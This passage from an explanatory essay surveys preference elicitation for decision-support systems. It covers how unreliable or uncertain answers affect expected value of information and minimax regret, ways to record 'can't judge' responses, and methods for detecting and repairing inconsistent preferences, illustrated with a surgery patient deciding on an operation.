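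If each source has a systematic error of 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 500 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The average regret per round then never shrinks to zero, however many sources the system consults.

### Smaller questions and "I don't know"

A person who can't answer a question as a whole may be able to answer parts of it. The system could ask the patient whether she could take six weeks off work, sleep on her back and manage without driving, rather than whether she would cope. Suppose the outcome depends on these three things and she judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. She would then get all three right 73% of the time. Even if a single error always led to the wrong recommendation, the EVOI would rise from 0.1 to about 2.3.

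This works only if the system knows which parts matter and how they combine. It doesn't help someone who understands both a law career and a philosophy career but can't weigh one against the other. Answering more questions also takes more effort. *Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses between kinds of question, such as rankings, by balancing the information each provides against the effort of answering it. But effort is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can answer some questions quickly and wrongly.

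Another option is to let people decline to choose. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people mark two states as equivalent and records the answer as halfway between preferring one and preferring the other. That makes sense for a near-tie. But if the patient says "I can't tell" about the operation and the system records a tie, it will infer that having the operation and declining it are worth about the same. That is wrong either way, because the true difference is 10 in one direction or the other.

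A system therefore needs separate answers for "about the same" and "I can't judge". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators call two replies a tie or choose "Both bad / cannot judge", but the second label doesn't separate annotators who can't judge from those who are certain that both replies are bad.

People can also say how sure they are of an answer. *Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019) extends regret-based methods to use these confidence levels, so the calculation still works when users contradict themselves. Adam and Destercke's later version is simpler to compute. If the sandwich customer picks fish over duck with a confidence of 0.7, the weights that conflict with this answer keep a plausibility of 0.3 instead of dropping to zero. If the customer then picks duck over ham with a confidence of 0.9,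 the plausibility of all weights below 0.7 drops to 0.1. The true weight of 0.9 is now among the most plausible, and the low maximum plausibility of 0.3 is a sign that something is inconsistent.

In the simulations where standard minimax regret had a real regret of 0.105, this method had a real regret of 0.044 when its confidence setting matched the users' true reliability. It stopped asking questions as soon as it detected an inconsistency.

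Repairing the inconsistency is harder. In *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (2023), Adam and Destercke report that the standard method recommended options 0.125 worse than the best on average. A naive correction nearly doubled this gap to 0.233, while their two most successful repairs reduced it to 0.046 and 0.007. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism in Robust Optimization* (2025) assumes consistent answers but sketches another repair, which adds a switch for each answer so that the calculation can reverse it.

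Contradictions can also reveal that the system has the wrong kind of utility function. Adam and Destercke simulated users whose preferences could involve interactions between features, which a simple weighted sum ignores. Their method detected a problem in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after 15. They explain that the remaining users did not really have such interactions. The method therefore eventually detected the users who did, but it missed most of them in the first five questions.

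None of this detects a mistake that someone makes consistently. A patient who always underestimates how hard recovery will be may never contradict herself, and she may be very confident.

### When no question is worth asking

A correct response model stops the system from relying on guesses, but it can also leave an important uncertainty unresolved. If the patient can only guess how she would cope, p is 50% and the question has an EVOI of zero. The system then makes a recommendation without asking anything, although knowing the truth would be worth 5.

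| Question | EVOI of asking | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, patient always right | 5 | 5 |
| Operation, patient right 51% of the time | 0.1 | 5 |
| Operation, patient guessing | 0 | 5 |
| Meal plan, patient always right | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two identical meal plans | 0 | 0 |

An EVOI of zero can mean that knowing the person's true preferences wouldn't improve the decision, or that the person can't answer the questions well enough to help. A system that stops asking when EVOI is low treats both cases the same way. It could distinguish them by also calculating the value of knowing the true preferences, much as Chajewska and colleagues used expected loss to decide when to stop. If that value is high and no question is worth asking, the patient may need other help, such as a second medical opinion or a conversation with people who have had the operation.

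Standard minimax regret fails in the opposite way. A system using it would ask the patient, treat her guess as a fact and report a regret of zero, even though her average loss would still be 5.

The system could also look for an action that is acceptable under every remaining possibility. Neither existing choice is, because having the operation and declining it can each turn out 10 worse than the alternative. Suppose the hospital also offers a reversible treatment, worth +4 if she copes and −1 if she doesn't. It is worth 1.5 on average, far more than the 0.1 that the system gains from asking her when she is right 51% of the time. Its maximum regret is 6 instead of 10, and she would learn from experience how well she copes. But many decisions have no reversible option, and a system that chooses only among the options it was given cannot add one.

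Even when a system can get answers, asking for them may not improve its score over the period measured. Freedman and colleagues applied their method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" were medical tests that differed in cost and accuracy. A baseline that vaccinated people at random and never ran a test scored slightly higher on average than their method, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. But the baseline did not identify which vaccine worked best, so its results would not help anyone choose one after the trial.
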